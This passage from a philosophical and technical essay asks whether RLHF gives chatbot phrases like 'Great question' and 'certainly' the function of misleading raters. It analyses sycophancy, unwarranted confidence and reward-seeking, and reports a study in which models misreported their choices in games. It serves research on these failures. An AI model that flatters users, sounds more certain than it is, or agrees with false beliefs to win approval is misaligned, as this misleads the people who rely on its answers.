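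If Grindrod is right, "Great question" already has the function of creating goodwill when preference training begins, and raters who reward it because it pleases them are reacting as hearers always have. The phrase would then keep its old function under RLHF, with raters as a new audience. As with Millikan's honey bee, the function would seem new only to someone who had described the old one too narrowly. To show that the phrase had a new function, one would need to find that raters rewarded an effect compliments don't ordinarily have. "Certainly" is a better case for the exaptation thesis. Among people it conveys that the speaker has good grounds, so if raters approve of it whether or not there are any grounds, they are plainly rewarding a different effect.

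Another candidate for the phrase's function is to serve next-token prediction by matching human text. Winning approval is a quite different effect, so RLHF would be co-opting an adaptation, as in Gould and Vrba's account of the feather. The exaptation thesis is strongest if this is the phrase's function.

Finally, the phrase may have had no function before RLHF. This follows if pretraining is imitation rather than selection. It could also be true if pretraining does select, because a model may use the phrase in situations that its training text never contained. A base model might open an answer about a spreadsheet formula with "Great question" only because it learned the phrase from interviews. No update would have favoured the phrase for that purpose. RLHF would then be co-opting a by-product, like the unfused joints in a young mammal's skull. Gould and Vrba would still call this an exaptation,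 but the new function would not replace an earlier one.

If pretraining counts as selection, it seems to give a phrase the function of prediction in settings that resemble the pretraining text, and no function in other settings. The phrase could also have its human function in either case, because that function comes from a different history. Garson accepts that different selection processes can give one trait different and even conflicting functions. For example, an antibody whose evolved function is to attack foreign particles might acquire, within one lifetime, the function of attacking healthy tissue. Harriet Fagerberg has objected to this feature of the theory, and Garson replies that the traditional theory has it too, since selection can favour a trait in individuals while opposing it in groups, as seems to happen with sexual aggression in water striders. A compliment could therefore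 have the functions of creating goodwill, matching human text and raising a score at once.

### Whether the last phase wins

On the modern-history theory, a trait's functions depend on recent selection. Preference training comes after pretraining, but the function that raters gave a compliment is its sole function in a finished chat model only if selection for the earlier effect has lapsed.

In many models, selection for matching text continues at least partly after pretraining. If the example answers in supervised fine-tuning contain compliments, that phase still favours compliments because they match the text. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed updates on the original pretraining data into the RLHF phase to keep the model from losing abilities, and those updates continue the earlier selection.

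The penalty for drifting from the earlier model is harder to classify. It favours resemblance to that model whether or not the model predicted text well, so one could say that it only preserves habits, as a low mutation rate does. But if a high score from the reward model counts as a proxy for raters' approval, then by the same reasoning, resemblance to the earlier model should count as a proxy for matching the text that model learned from.

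The penalty also discourages change in both directions. Suppose a model opens 5% of its answers with a compliment before RLHF and 30% afterwards. If compliments had not affected the reward, the penalty would have kept the rate near 5%, so it helps to maintain the habit. It also limited the rise to 30%, so only the reward can explain that rise. On the modern-history theory, the habit would keep its old function and gain a new one, and only the new function would explain the increase.

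Training can give a phrase a new function only if some answers use the phrase and others don't. Once every answer opens with "Great question", the scores can no longer favour the phrase. Schwartz raised the same difficulty about vital traits that hardly vary. The reward must also depend on the phrase itself rather than on the length of the answers that contain it.

On Griffiths's definition of recent selection, how quickly an old function lapses depends on how quickly useless habits decay. In a model, further training for other purposes can play the role of mutation by overwriting habits that are no longer rewarded. The number of updates this takes is the equivalent of Griffiths's evolutionarily significant period. Researchers could measure it by removing every pressure that favours compliments, continuing to train the model on other things, and counting the updates until compliments become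 rare. If preference training takes fewer updates than that, the predictive function will still count as recent at the end of preference training, even if the selection behind that function stopped completely.

The same measure applies to any training after RLHF, such as reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A program that checks answers usually gives the same reward with or without a compliment. If this phase comes last, it gives the compliment no function of its own, and a long enough phase would also make the habit a vestige of its earlier function, winning raters' approval. In practice, the habit might disappear after going unrewarded for that long.

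### Once the weights are frozen

After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed. The model may answer millions of people, but their reactions don't change how likely it is to compliment the next user. Selection on its phrases has stopped, so applying the modern-history theory requires deciding whether selection during training still counts as recent.

If "recent" refers to calendar time or to the number of conversations, the compliment would eventually lose its function and become a vestige, even though the model went on producing it exactly as before. Under Griffiths's definition, the functions that a phrase has at the end of training are permanent, because frozen weights don't decay and so no amount of use adds up to a significant period.

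This seems the better answer, because a time limit was meant to exclude traits that selection had stopped protecting from damage, and here there is no damage to protect them from. It also agrees with Garson's view that having a function is a historical property, like being a sibling. But it means that a model could still have the function of pleasing raters long after those raters had changed their minds about flattery.

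This is harder to defend on Schwartz's continuing-usefulness account, which requires that the effect still help the trait's bearers to survive. A frozen model could be said to survive if a company keeps running it, and its compliments help it survive if they keep customers. Selection would then act on whole models, which might form a population in Garson's sense because they compete for the same users and computing hardware. If a company retained one model rather than another because users enjoyed its praise, the compliment would acquire the function of pleasing users, which is different from pleasing the people paid to rate it.

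A model may also have functions that last only as long as a conversation. Grindrod discusses a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that worked examples in a prompt can give a model such a function, because they set a standard of correctness for the task. But a function that ends with the conversation can't explain why the model flatters the next user.

### Functions that come from people's purposes

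Garson doesn't intend the generalized theory to cover artefacts, and a chat model is an artefact. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes dropping etiological functions, which derive from a thing's history, and starting from what people want an AI system for. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if agents design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

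It is less obvious how intentions could give functions to a system's parts. The paper cites Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), which argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. The paper proposes that a component has a function if it contributes to the function of the whole system, whatever anyone believes about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this account forming the structures was a function of the minerals.

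Deployment functions resemble Cummins's causal-role functions, but they add a standard of success. People want the system to do something in particular, so a component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning rather than just playing a different causal role. The main argument for preferring deployment functions to etiological functions is that researchers who study the insides of models typically want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use models for, whereas training may have stabilized a component for something else.

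The proposal concerns internal components, but it extends naturally to phrases. In a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions, "certainly" contributes by marking the answers that users can rely on, so it malfunctions when it introduces a guess. "Great question" may contribute nothing to answering factual questions, and if so it has no function there. If praise leads the model to endorse a user's mistake, the system as a whole is failing. The selected-effect theories can imply the opposite. If training retained confident wording because it won approval for right and wrong answers alike, then confident wording that wins approval for a wrong answer is doing what training selected it to do.

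Whether flattery is a malfunction depends on whose purposes count. The definition refers to people who design, deploy or use the system, and they may want different things. A company could deploy a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and somebody could use it to check a medical fact. A compliment that prolongs the conversation and distracts from an error then serves the company's purpose but defeats the user's. This is a problem for the definition but not a reason to reject it, since Garson also has to accept conflicting functions.

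A bigger limitation is that deployment functions don't explain why a model has a habit. A model can flatter without anyone wanting it to. An engineer who calls flattery a malfunction still needs to know what caused it, and one possible cause is that raters approved of earlier flattery.

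## When a rewarded phrase counts as deceptive

Philosophers traditionally define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. This definition could rule out deception by chatbots too quickly, because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. It would also exclude much of the deception that biologists study. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, though the fireflies presumably don't intend to cause a false belief.

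### Definitions that need no intention

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki define deception by the sender's benefit instead of its intention. In their definition, quoted in Birch's *Altruistic Deception* (2019), deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is not the case. Birch objects that this is far too permissive, because almost any response would be appropriate to some imaginable meaning. Fleeing would be the right response to an alarm call that meant "a 4x4 full of poachers is coming", but a call isn't deceptive just because the receiver flees, the sender benefits and there are no poachers.

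The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception using probabilities rather than meanings. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of some other state. The signal is deceptive if the sender transmits misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis write in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that Skyrms measures the benefit by comparing the sender's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the truth.

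Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that its sender benefits from sending, but they think he got the details of both conditions wrong. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from a third to a half. One of those cups is empty, so the probability of something false has risen. Skyrms's definition counts this as misinformation, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

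Under this correction, once male fireflies' responses have adjusted to the mimics, a flash means only that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, which is true. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is then no longer deceptive, though it was when the mimicry began. Birch counts this against them because biologists treat such cases as core examples of deception.

Their other correction concerns benefit. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points in a situation where the sender would get nothing if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms's definition counts the signal as deceptive. But an uninformative signal would earn 12 points, and selection in that game makes the misleading signal rarer, so its use could be an accident. Similarly, in training, a wrong answer containing "certainly" might score better than an open admission of guesswork but worse than the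 same answer stated plainly. Training would then tend to remove the word.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception by function instead of benefit. They call a state deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state and does cause one. By function they mean an effect the state was selected for, though someone's intention can also give it a function. Requiring a function separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near misinforms the other monkeys but doesn't deceive them, since such calls exist because they were right often enough.

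Artiga and Paternotte also imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population start misusing an existing signal. They regard this as something like a collective error, because the misleading effect did not help spread the new usage. Similarly, a base model that writes "certainly" in wrong answers learned the word by predicting text, so these uses are errors unless later training favours them because they mislead. The selection could be quite recent, since Artiga and Paternotte adopt the modern-history theory of function.

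The functional account also covers people who mislead without meaning to. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils, which was thought beautiful, plausibly because large pupils suggest sexual arousal. If so, the extract worked by creating a false impression of arousal, and that was its function, even though the women wanted only to look attractive and didn't know why it worked. Similarly, a phrase could win raters' approval by misleading them without the developers or the raters knowing.

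### Objections, and deception as mimicry

Birch objects that the functional account leaves "misinformative" undefined. If we use Skyrms's definition, the account counts too many signals as deceptive. Suppose an animal has only one alarm call for two kinds of predator. Every call raises the probability of the absent predator as well as the present one, and the call exists because of the state it produces in listeners. The account would classify the call as deceptive, even though the caller is informing the others as well as it can.

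Birch proposes that a deceptive signal draws a response that exists because it benefits receivers in a different situation, and does so by making that situation seem more likely. Selection must also have maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of the response. Deception doesn't have to harm the receiver, and pied babblers seem to deceive their young in a way that benefits them. Adults of this southern African bird make a purring call when they feed their nestlings, who learn to associate it with food. After an alarm, the adults make the same call, with no food to offer, to draw the fledglings away from a predator.

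Confident wording fits Birch's pattern well. People benefit from deferring to a confident speaker when confidence goes with knowledge, and they can defer in the same way to a confident wrong answer.

In the later *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) answer Birch by narrowing their definition. On the new definition, a deceptive trait is a partial copy of something, and its function is to cause the same representation in the receiver as the original would, but a false one. A stick insect, for example, causes a predator to represent a twig. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. Their resemblance hides which species a predator has met but doesn't produce a false representation, so Artiga and Paternotte don't count it as deception. The same reply applies to the alarm call for two predators. A human lie does count, because it copies what an honest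 speaker would say.

This version depends on what it takes to represent something falsely, a question Artiga and Paternotte leave open. That is a minor difficulty for human readers, because people plainly have false beliefs.

A copied phrase is mimicry in this sense only if it also has the function of causing a false representation. Language models copy human phrases by design, including compliments, but pretraining favours a phrase for matching the text, regardless of its effect on readers. The copying becomes deceptive only if later selection favours phrases because of what they lead readers to believe.

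Even then, the deception may not be exploitative. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez uses a game from Skyrms to describe a signalling arrangement halfway between the sender's ideal and the receiver's. Two parties looking for a fair compromise might well choose it. But it includes a signal that sometimes lowers the probability of the true state from 33% to 30%, to the sender's advantage, which makes the signal deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard. Martínez doesn't contest the definition, but he denies that the sender is manipulating the receiver, because what matters to both is the whole arrangement and not any single signal. A student who wants encouragement might likewise be glad, on balance, of a tutor that overpraises a little, and the praise could then be functionally deceptive without exploiting the student.

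### Winning approval and misleading the rater

If training gives phrases functions at all, winning approval can be the function of anything raters like, including a clear and honest explanation. A phrase has the function of misleading raters only if it wins approval *by* giving them a false belief. The western hog-nosed snake, for example, plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. This display has the function of misleading predators if it deters them because they take the snake for a corpse, but not if it deters them only because they can't stand the smell.

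A phrase could also mislead raters without that being its function. Suppose raters like "Great question" because it is friendly, and some of them also come to think too highly of the question. If this doesn't affect which response they choose, it is a by-product of the phrase's success, and Birch's condition about selection excludes it.

The test is whether raters would still reward the phrase if they knew the truth. This borrows Skyrms's baseline, but the comparison has to isolate the phrase, because a rater who learns that an answer is wrong will mark it down with or without "certainly". The test therefore needs two versions of a response that differ only in the phrase, compared by both informed and uninformed raters. Suppose uninformed raters choose the version with the phrase 70% of the time and informed raters choose it 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Then 15 points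 of the phrase's 20-point advantage among uninformed raters depend on what they don't know, and the other 5 must come from something else, perhaps style.

A phrase has the function of misleading raters only if it produced or sustained the false belief that led them to reward it. A positive result doesn't quite establish this, because the raters may have held the belief before they read the response. In that case, the phrase was rewarded because of their mistake but didn't cause it.

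"Great question" is probably a weak candidate for deception. Raters can usually see for themselves when a question is ordinary, and if they reward the phrase anyway, they are probably rewarding courtesy. They might not know that the model uses it with nearly everyone, and those who took it for a considered judgment might stop valuing it if they found this out. But I'd guess that most people already treat the bare phrase as a formula. More specific praise is a stronger candidate. If a model calls a poor business plan unusually insightful, someone could believe it.

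**Agreement with a false belief.** Suppose a user asserts something false, the model agrees, and a rater who shares the belief prefers this to a correction. The rater would probably prefer the correction after learning the truth, but that alone doesn't show that the agreement misled anyone, because the rater was already wrong. To count as deceptive, the agreement would have to strengthen the belief, or sustain it when the rater would otherwise have begun to doubt it, and be preferred because of that effect. Artiga and Paternotte count maintaining a false representation as deception. To test this, an experimenter would need to measure raters' beliefs before and after they read the response, as well as their choices.

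**Unwarranted confidence.** With unwarranted confidence, the false belief is more likely to come from the phrase itself. A rater who can't check an answer may take "certainly" as evidence that the answer is right, and choose it for that reason. If the same rater learned that the model was guessing, they would give the word little weight. Some raters might still prefer the confident wording because they find hedged prose tiresome, and in those cases it would win approval without misleading them. A function to mislead seems to me more plausible here than in the other two cases.

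### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, both before and after preference training. Before training, it uses "certainly" in 54 of its 60 right answers and 8 of its 40 wrong ones, so an answer with "certainly" has an 87% chance (54/62) of being right. After training, it uses the word in 57 of its right answers and 32 of its wrong ones, and the chance falls to 64% (57/89).

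How much this matters depends on the reader. One reader still interprets "certainly" by how reliable it was before training, another adjusts to the new pattern, and a third ignores the word. We can compare their accuracy with the Brier rule, one of the measures that Fallis and Lewis discuss. It scores each answer by the squared difference between the reader's probability that the answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last column averages these scores over all 100 answers, including those without "certainly", and lower is better.

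| Reader | Probability given to a "certainly" answer | Share of those answers that are right | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87% | 87% | 0.12 |
| After training, keeps the old interpretation | 87% | 64% | 0.28 |
| After training, adjusts | 64% | 64% | 0.23 |
| After training, ignores the word | 60% | 64% | 0.24 |

Readers who still interpret "certainly" the old way now do worse than readers who ignore it. Those who adjust their interpretation do slightly better than those who ignore the word, but it has lost most of its value as information.

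Even before training, "certainly" misled readers on the 8 wrong answers that contained it, raising their estimate of the chance that an answer was right from 60% to 87%. These were errors, like the capuchin's mistaken alarm. After training, a reader who still interprets the word the old way makes the same mistake on 32 answers. In the extra 24, the word could have a function to mislead, provided that raters rewarded it in wrong answers because it made them think the answers were right. The share of right answers containing "certainly" rose only slightly, from 90% to 95%, and that rise needs no such explanation.

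For the reader who adjusts, "certainly" raises the estimate only from 60% to 64%. In a wrong answer, this still moves the estimate away from the truth, so the word remains slightly misleading on both Skyrms's definition and Fallis and Lewis's. But a rater who reads it this way has little reason to reward it as evidence of a right answer. If raters adjusted as fast as the model changed, the pressure to use the word would mostly disappear, and any further spread would have to come from something like tone. Godfrey-Smith has proposed defining deception by this kind of instability, so that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common. Fallis and Lewis reject this definition but agree that deception and instability often go together.

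In RLHF, however, the reward model may not adjust in time. Developers train it on raters' choices among earlier outputs, when "certainly" was still a good sign. Unless they collect new comparisons and retrain it, the reward model can, like a reader who keeps the old interpretation, go on scoring the word as it did before while the language model uses it in more wrong answers.

This complicates the case for deception, because the whole rise from 20% to 80% could happen without any rater seeing the new uses, and the raters' original trust in the word was reasonable. One could say that the word deceives the reward model, and Fallis and Lewis remark in passing that we might want to speak of deceiving simple machines. But that is different from claiming that the word succeeds because it misleads people.

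### The rater and the user

Raters' approval determines which phrases training reinforces, but the people a phrase might later mislead are mostly users. If raters rewarded "certainly" because it gave them false confidence in wrong answers, and it now does the same to users, it is performing the function that training gave it, even though no user took part in the training. If a well-informed user isn't fooled, the phrase still has that function but fails to perform it, and no deception takes place on Artiga and Paternotte's definition.

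A phrase can also mislead users without having the function of misleading anyone. Raters may reward "Great question" as a mere courtesy, while a lonely or inexperienced user takes it as real admiration. This might do as much harm as deception, and a developer would have as much reason to prevent it, but the remedy is different because raters reward the phrase for a different reason. Giving raters better information would reduce the reward for a phrase that succeeds by misleading them, but not for one they reward as politeness.

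Users also interpret "certainly" in a way they learned mostly from other people. Gregory McWhirter, whose view Fallis and Lewis discuss, holds that receivers respond to the way a population of senders uses a signal on average, and that a sender misuses the signal by departing from that average. He counts misuse as deceptive if it also benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If a chatbot is right 64% of the time when it says "certainly", and its users are used to 87%, it would be misusing the word on this account. Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population of senders can use a signal deceptively in the same way, so deception doesn't require a sender to depart from the average. Their objection may be relevant if many chatbots acquire the same habit.

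### Whether the deception would be new

People flattered each other insincerely long before chatbots existed. On Grindrod's view, a model's phrases can belong to the same lineage as human speech. So if compliments became common in human writing partly because they misled people, a model might inherit that function along with the words. Raters who fell for the flattery would then only be maintaining an old function, and the flattery would be deceptive without being an exaptation.

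The history is probably more mixed than this. Artiga and Paternotte point out that deception builds on the existing meaning of a message, and insincere praise works only because people often praise sincerely. A compliment in human text may therefore belong to an honest practice or to a deceptive one that depends on the honest one. "Great question" seems to have spread mainly as a courtesy, so misleading people would be a fairly new function for it. Lavish personal flattery is more likely to have had that function already.

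"Certainly" is easier to classify, because most of the confident prose in pretraining text was justified. If a model now attaches "certainly" to its guesses because the word misled raters, then misleading them is a new function, one the word didn't have in most of the text the model learned it from.

### How AI researchers define deception

AI researchers have also looked for definitions of deception that avoid intention. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, discuss deceptive language as a behavioural problem that can result when designers misspecify what they want. They think it is unclear whether current systems have intent, and they note that one can treat a system as pursuing an objective if this predicts its behaviour well, even if the objective corresponds to nothing obvious inside it.

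Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapt a functional definition from research on animals. They call a model's output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or context, and if a credulous, rational recipient who acted on it would serve the goals in the model's prompt. They tested 18 models in two-player games. In the standard version, the model chose option A or B and sent a message to the other player, who then chose. Without being told to deceive, all the models misreported their choices in at least some conditions, generally more often when it could win them points.

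Taylor and Bergen define the benefit by the current prompt, whereas Artiga and Paternotte define function by history. Suppose a prompt asks only for an accurate assessment of an essay, and the model overpraises it because overpraise used to mislead raters into approving. This is deceptive on the historical account but not on Taylor and Bergen's, because the praise doesn't help the model do what the prompt asks. Taylor and Bergen also distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces incorrect information. They therefore wouldn't count "certainly" in a wrong answer as deception if the model had no access to the right one, however much raters had rewarded the word.

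A stricter definition of deception could require that the false belief serve one of the system's own goals, or that the system have states that work like beliefs and desires. A history of misleading raters would then not be enough. For example, the model might have to represent an answer as doubtful but call it certain because of something like a desire for the reader to believe it. Evidence for that would have to come from inside the model, while the functional claim depends mainly on why raters chose the phrase.

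## Mathematical evidence: how optimizing a reward amplifies existing habits

Raters' approval can give a phrase a new function only if that approval affects how often the model uses the phrase. We can calculate this effect exactly for an idealized version of RLHF.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt x, the ideal outcome of RLHF is the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

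Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that response. The first term is the average score. Training starts from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model after SFT (*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, 2025). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new model favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes β as how much reward it takes to justify moving a certain distance from the reference model.

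At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This means that r(x,y) − β log(π/π_ref) must have the same value for every response. Rearranging gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Each response's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), divided by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO has the same objective, so it has the same ideal solution.

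Suppose every flattering response scores exactly one point more than every other response to the same prompt. The odds of flattery then rise by a factor of exp(1/β):

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Flattery, starting from 10% | Flattery, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% | 55 in a million |

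The same reward makes a minority habit the norm but leaves a very rare one negligible. The rare habit would appear in half of all responses only if β fell to about 0.07, and a habit with zero probability in the reference model would stay at zero.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first response to the second. A one-point gap means that raters prefer the flattering response 73% of the time. Even a slight preference among raters can cause a large change in the model. If they preferred the flattering response only 55% of the time, the gap would be 0.2 points, but at β = 0.05 flattery would still rise from 10% to 86%.

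Reweighting can also make a phrase less informative. Suppose the reference model compliments 19% of good questions and 1% of poor ones, and a compliment earns one extra point in both cases. At β = 0.25, the new model compliments 93% of good questions and 36% of poor ones. A compliment was 19 times as likely after a good question as after a poor one, and is now about 2.6 times as likely. This change comes from the same one-point bonus that makes compliments more common overall. The reward doesn't favour praising poor questions in particular, so indiscriminate praise need not be a secondary adaptation, though it may look like one.

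The ideal solution therefore only reweights variation that earlier phases supplied, which is what the exaptation thesis needs for co-option.

### How real training differs

Nobody computes this solution for a language model, because there are too many possible responses to enumerate. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, developers approximate it with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which samples responses from the current model and adjusts the weights according to their scores. Sampling makes it even harder for a rare habit to spread. If a model answered each of the roughly 31,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' RLHF phase once, a one-in-a-million habit would have about a 3% chance of appearing.

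The usual way of adjusting weights also holds back rare policies. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a model that chooses among several fixed policies, each with an adjustable number that determines its probability. Under ordinary gradient ascent, that number changes in proportion to both the policy's current probability and its advantage in reward. With the same one-point advantage over the alternatives, a policy with a probability of one in a million gets an update about 90,000 times smaller than one at 10%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

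Generalization can instead make a rare habit more common. The formula applies to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that reinforces a compliment on an essay may also change how the model answers a question about tax. Flattery could become common on prompts where the reference model almost never flattered. Repeated training could also amplify a rare habit. If developers ran three rounds at β = 0.25, each time using the latest model as the new reference, the one-in-a-million habit in the table would reach 14%.

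For these reasons, a flattering chat model isn't proof that its reference model flattered at a noticeable rate. That has to be measured.

### Covariance with reward

The solution also shows how fast a trait spreads as the pressure to score well increases. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimization, and write p_t(y) for the new probability of response y. Differentiating the solution gives

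$$\frac{d p_t(y)}{dt} = p_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r_t\big),$$

where r̄_t is the current average reward. A response gains probability if it scores above average and loses probability if it scores below. Now let g(y) be 1 if a response has the trait, such as an opening compliment, and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency is the sum of g(y)p_t(y) over all responses, so its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \sum_y g(y)\,p_t(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r_t\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r).$$

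A trait spreads as long as its covariance with reward is positive. If a response either has the trait or lacks it, and q is the trait's current frequency, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference in average reward between responses with the trait and those without it. In the flattery example, the difference is always one point, so the rate of spread is 0.09 when flattery is at 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.12 at 86%. Flattery spreads fastest at 50% because that is where responses vary most in whether they flatter.

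Biologists know the first of these equations as the replicator equation, in which a type grows at a rate set by how far its fitness exceeds the average. The second resembles an equation that George Price published in 1970. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it as

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its fitness (for example, its number of offspring), w̄ is the average fitness, and Δz is the difference in trait value between offspring and parent. The first term is the change due to selection. The second is the change due to transmission, such as when offspring differ systematically from their parents.

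The total change from the reference model to the ideal solution matches Price's equation exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that this change equals the covariance between the trait and exp(r/β) among the reference model's responses, divided by Z. That is Price's first term, with exp(r/β) as fitness and Z as average fitness. Price's second term is zero because reweighting changes how common a response is without changing its content.

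*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses Price's equation to describe learning algorithms and natural selection with one law. But the equation can't show whether training gives phrases functions, because it applies equally well to the rocks on a beach that Garson's critics cite, whose hardness helps them last but has no function.

### Selection of confidence, and selection for it

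A positive covariance doesn't show what caused the reward. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy in which balls of various sizes fall through ever smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because their size gets them through the holes.

Confident wording could spread in the same way. Suppose a reference model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times, using "certainly" in 54 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. The reward is one point for a right answer, with nothing added for the word. At β = 1, the ideal solution raises the share of right answers from 60% to 80% and the share containing "certainly" from 62% to 76%. The word spreads only because it accompanies right answers, so its spread isn't evidence that training selected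 it for pleasing raters.

In this example "certainly" still appears in 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the reward had been for the word itself, it would now appear in 40% of wrong answers. The same comparison may mislead in real models, because a network may be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An update that reinforces "certainly" in right answers would then make it more common in wrong ones too, even if raters cared only about correctness. A better test is to change only the word and see whether the reward changes.

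Even that test shows only that training selected for the wording. The covariance is the same whether raters reward the wording because it misleads them or because they like its style.

### From raters' bias to sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the covariance result to prompts where the user has a false belief. Each response either agrees with the belief or corrects it. The paper assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward model has unlimited data and complete freedom to fit the raters' choices.

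Its main result is that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the reference model's agreeing responses than for its corrections. When optimization is weak, comparing the average scores is enough. Stronger optimization (smaller β) gives more weight to the few highest-scoring responses, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and 1% score 5. Agreement becomes rarer at β = 1 but more common at β = 0.5. The size of the change also depends on how much the reference model varies between agreeing and correcting, so a model that almost always corrects a given mistake has little agreement to amplify.

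The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits raters' choices, agreement gets a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it in these pairs is positive. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs even though corrections get a higher reward on average. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative.

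Raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that raters' own false beliefs make rewards more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. These beliefs also make deception harder to show, since the rater didn't get them from the response.

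The paper tests its theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, the experimenters instructed a model to write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Because the model was told whether to agree, these scores are better evidence of which responses the reward models favor than of what a model would say without those instructions.

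A second test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and fell on the other prompts. This supports the prediction about the direction of change. But best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, so the test provides little evidence about how a habit generalizes during training.

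The proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its rate in the reference model. If every agreeing response scored one point more than every response that corrected the belief, the penalty would be one point. Among all models that don't agree more often than the reference model, the one this penalty produces is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before preference training.

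Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. A model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. The paper does not test whether its minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder ones do, though it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalizing agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

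### Which traits spread when training is varied

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that change a trait's frequency. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (kinds of training task). One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly.

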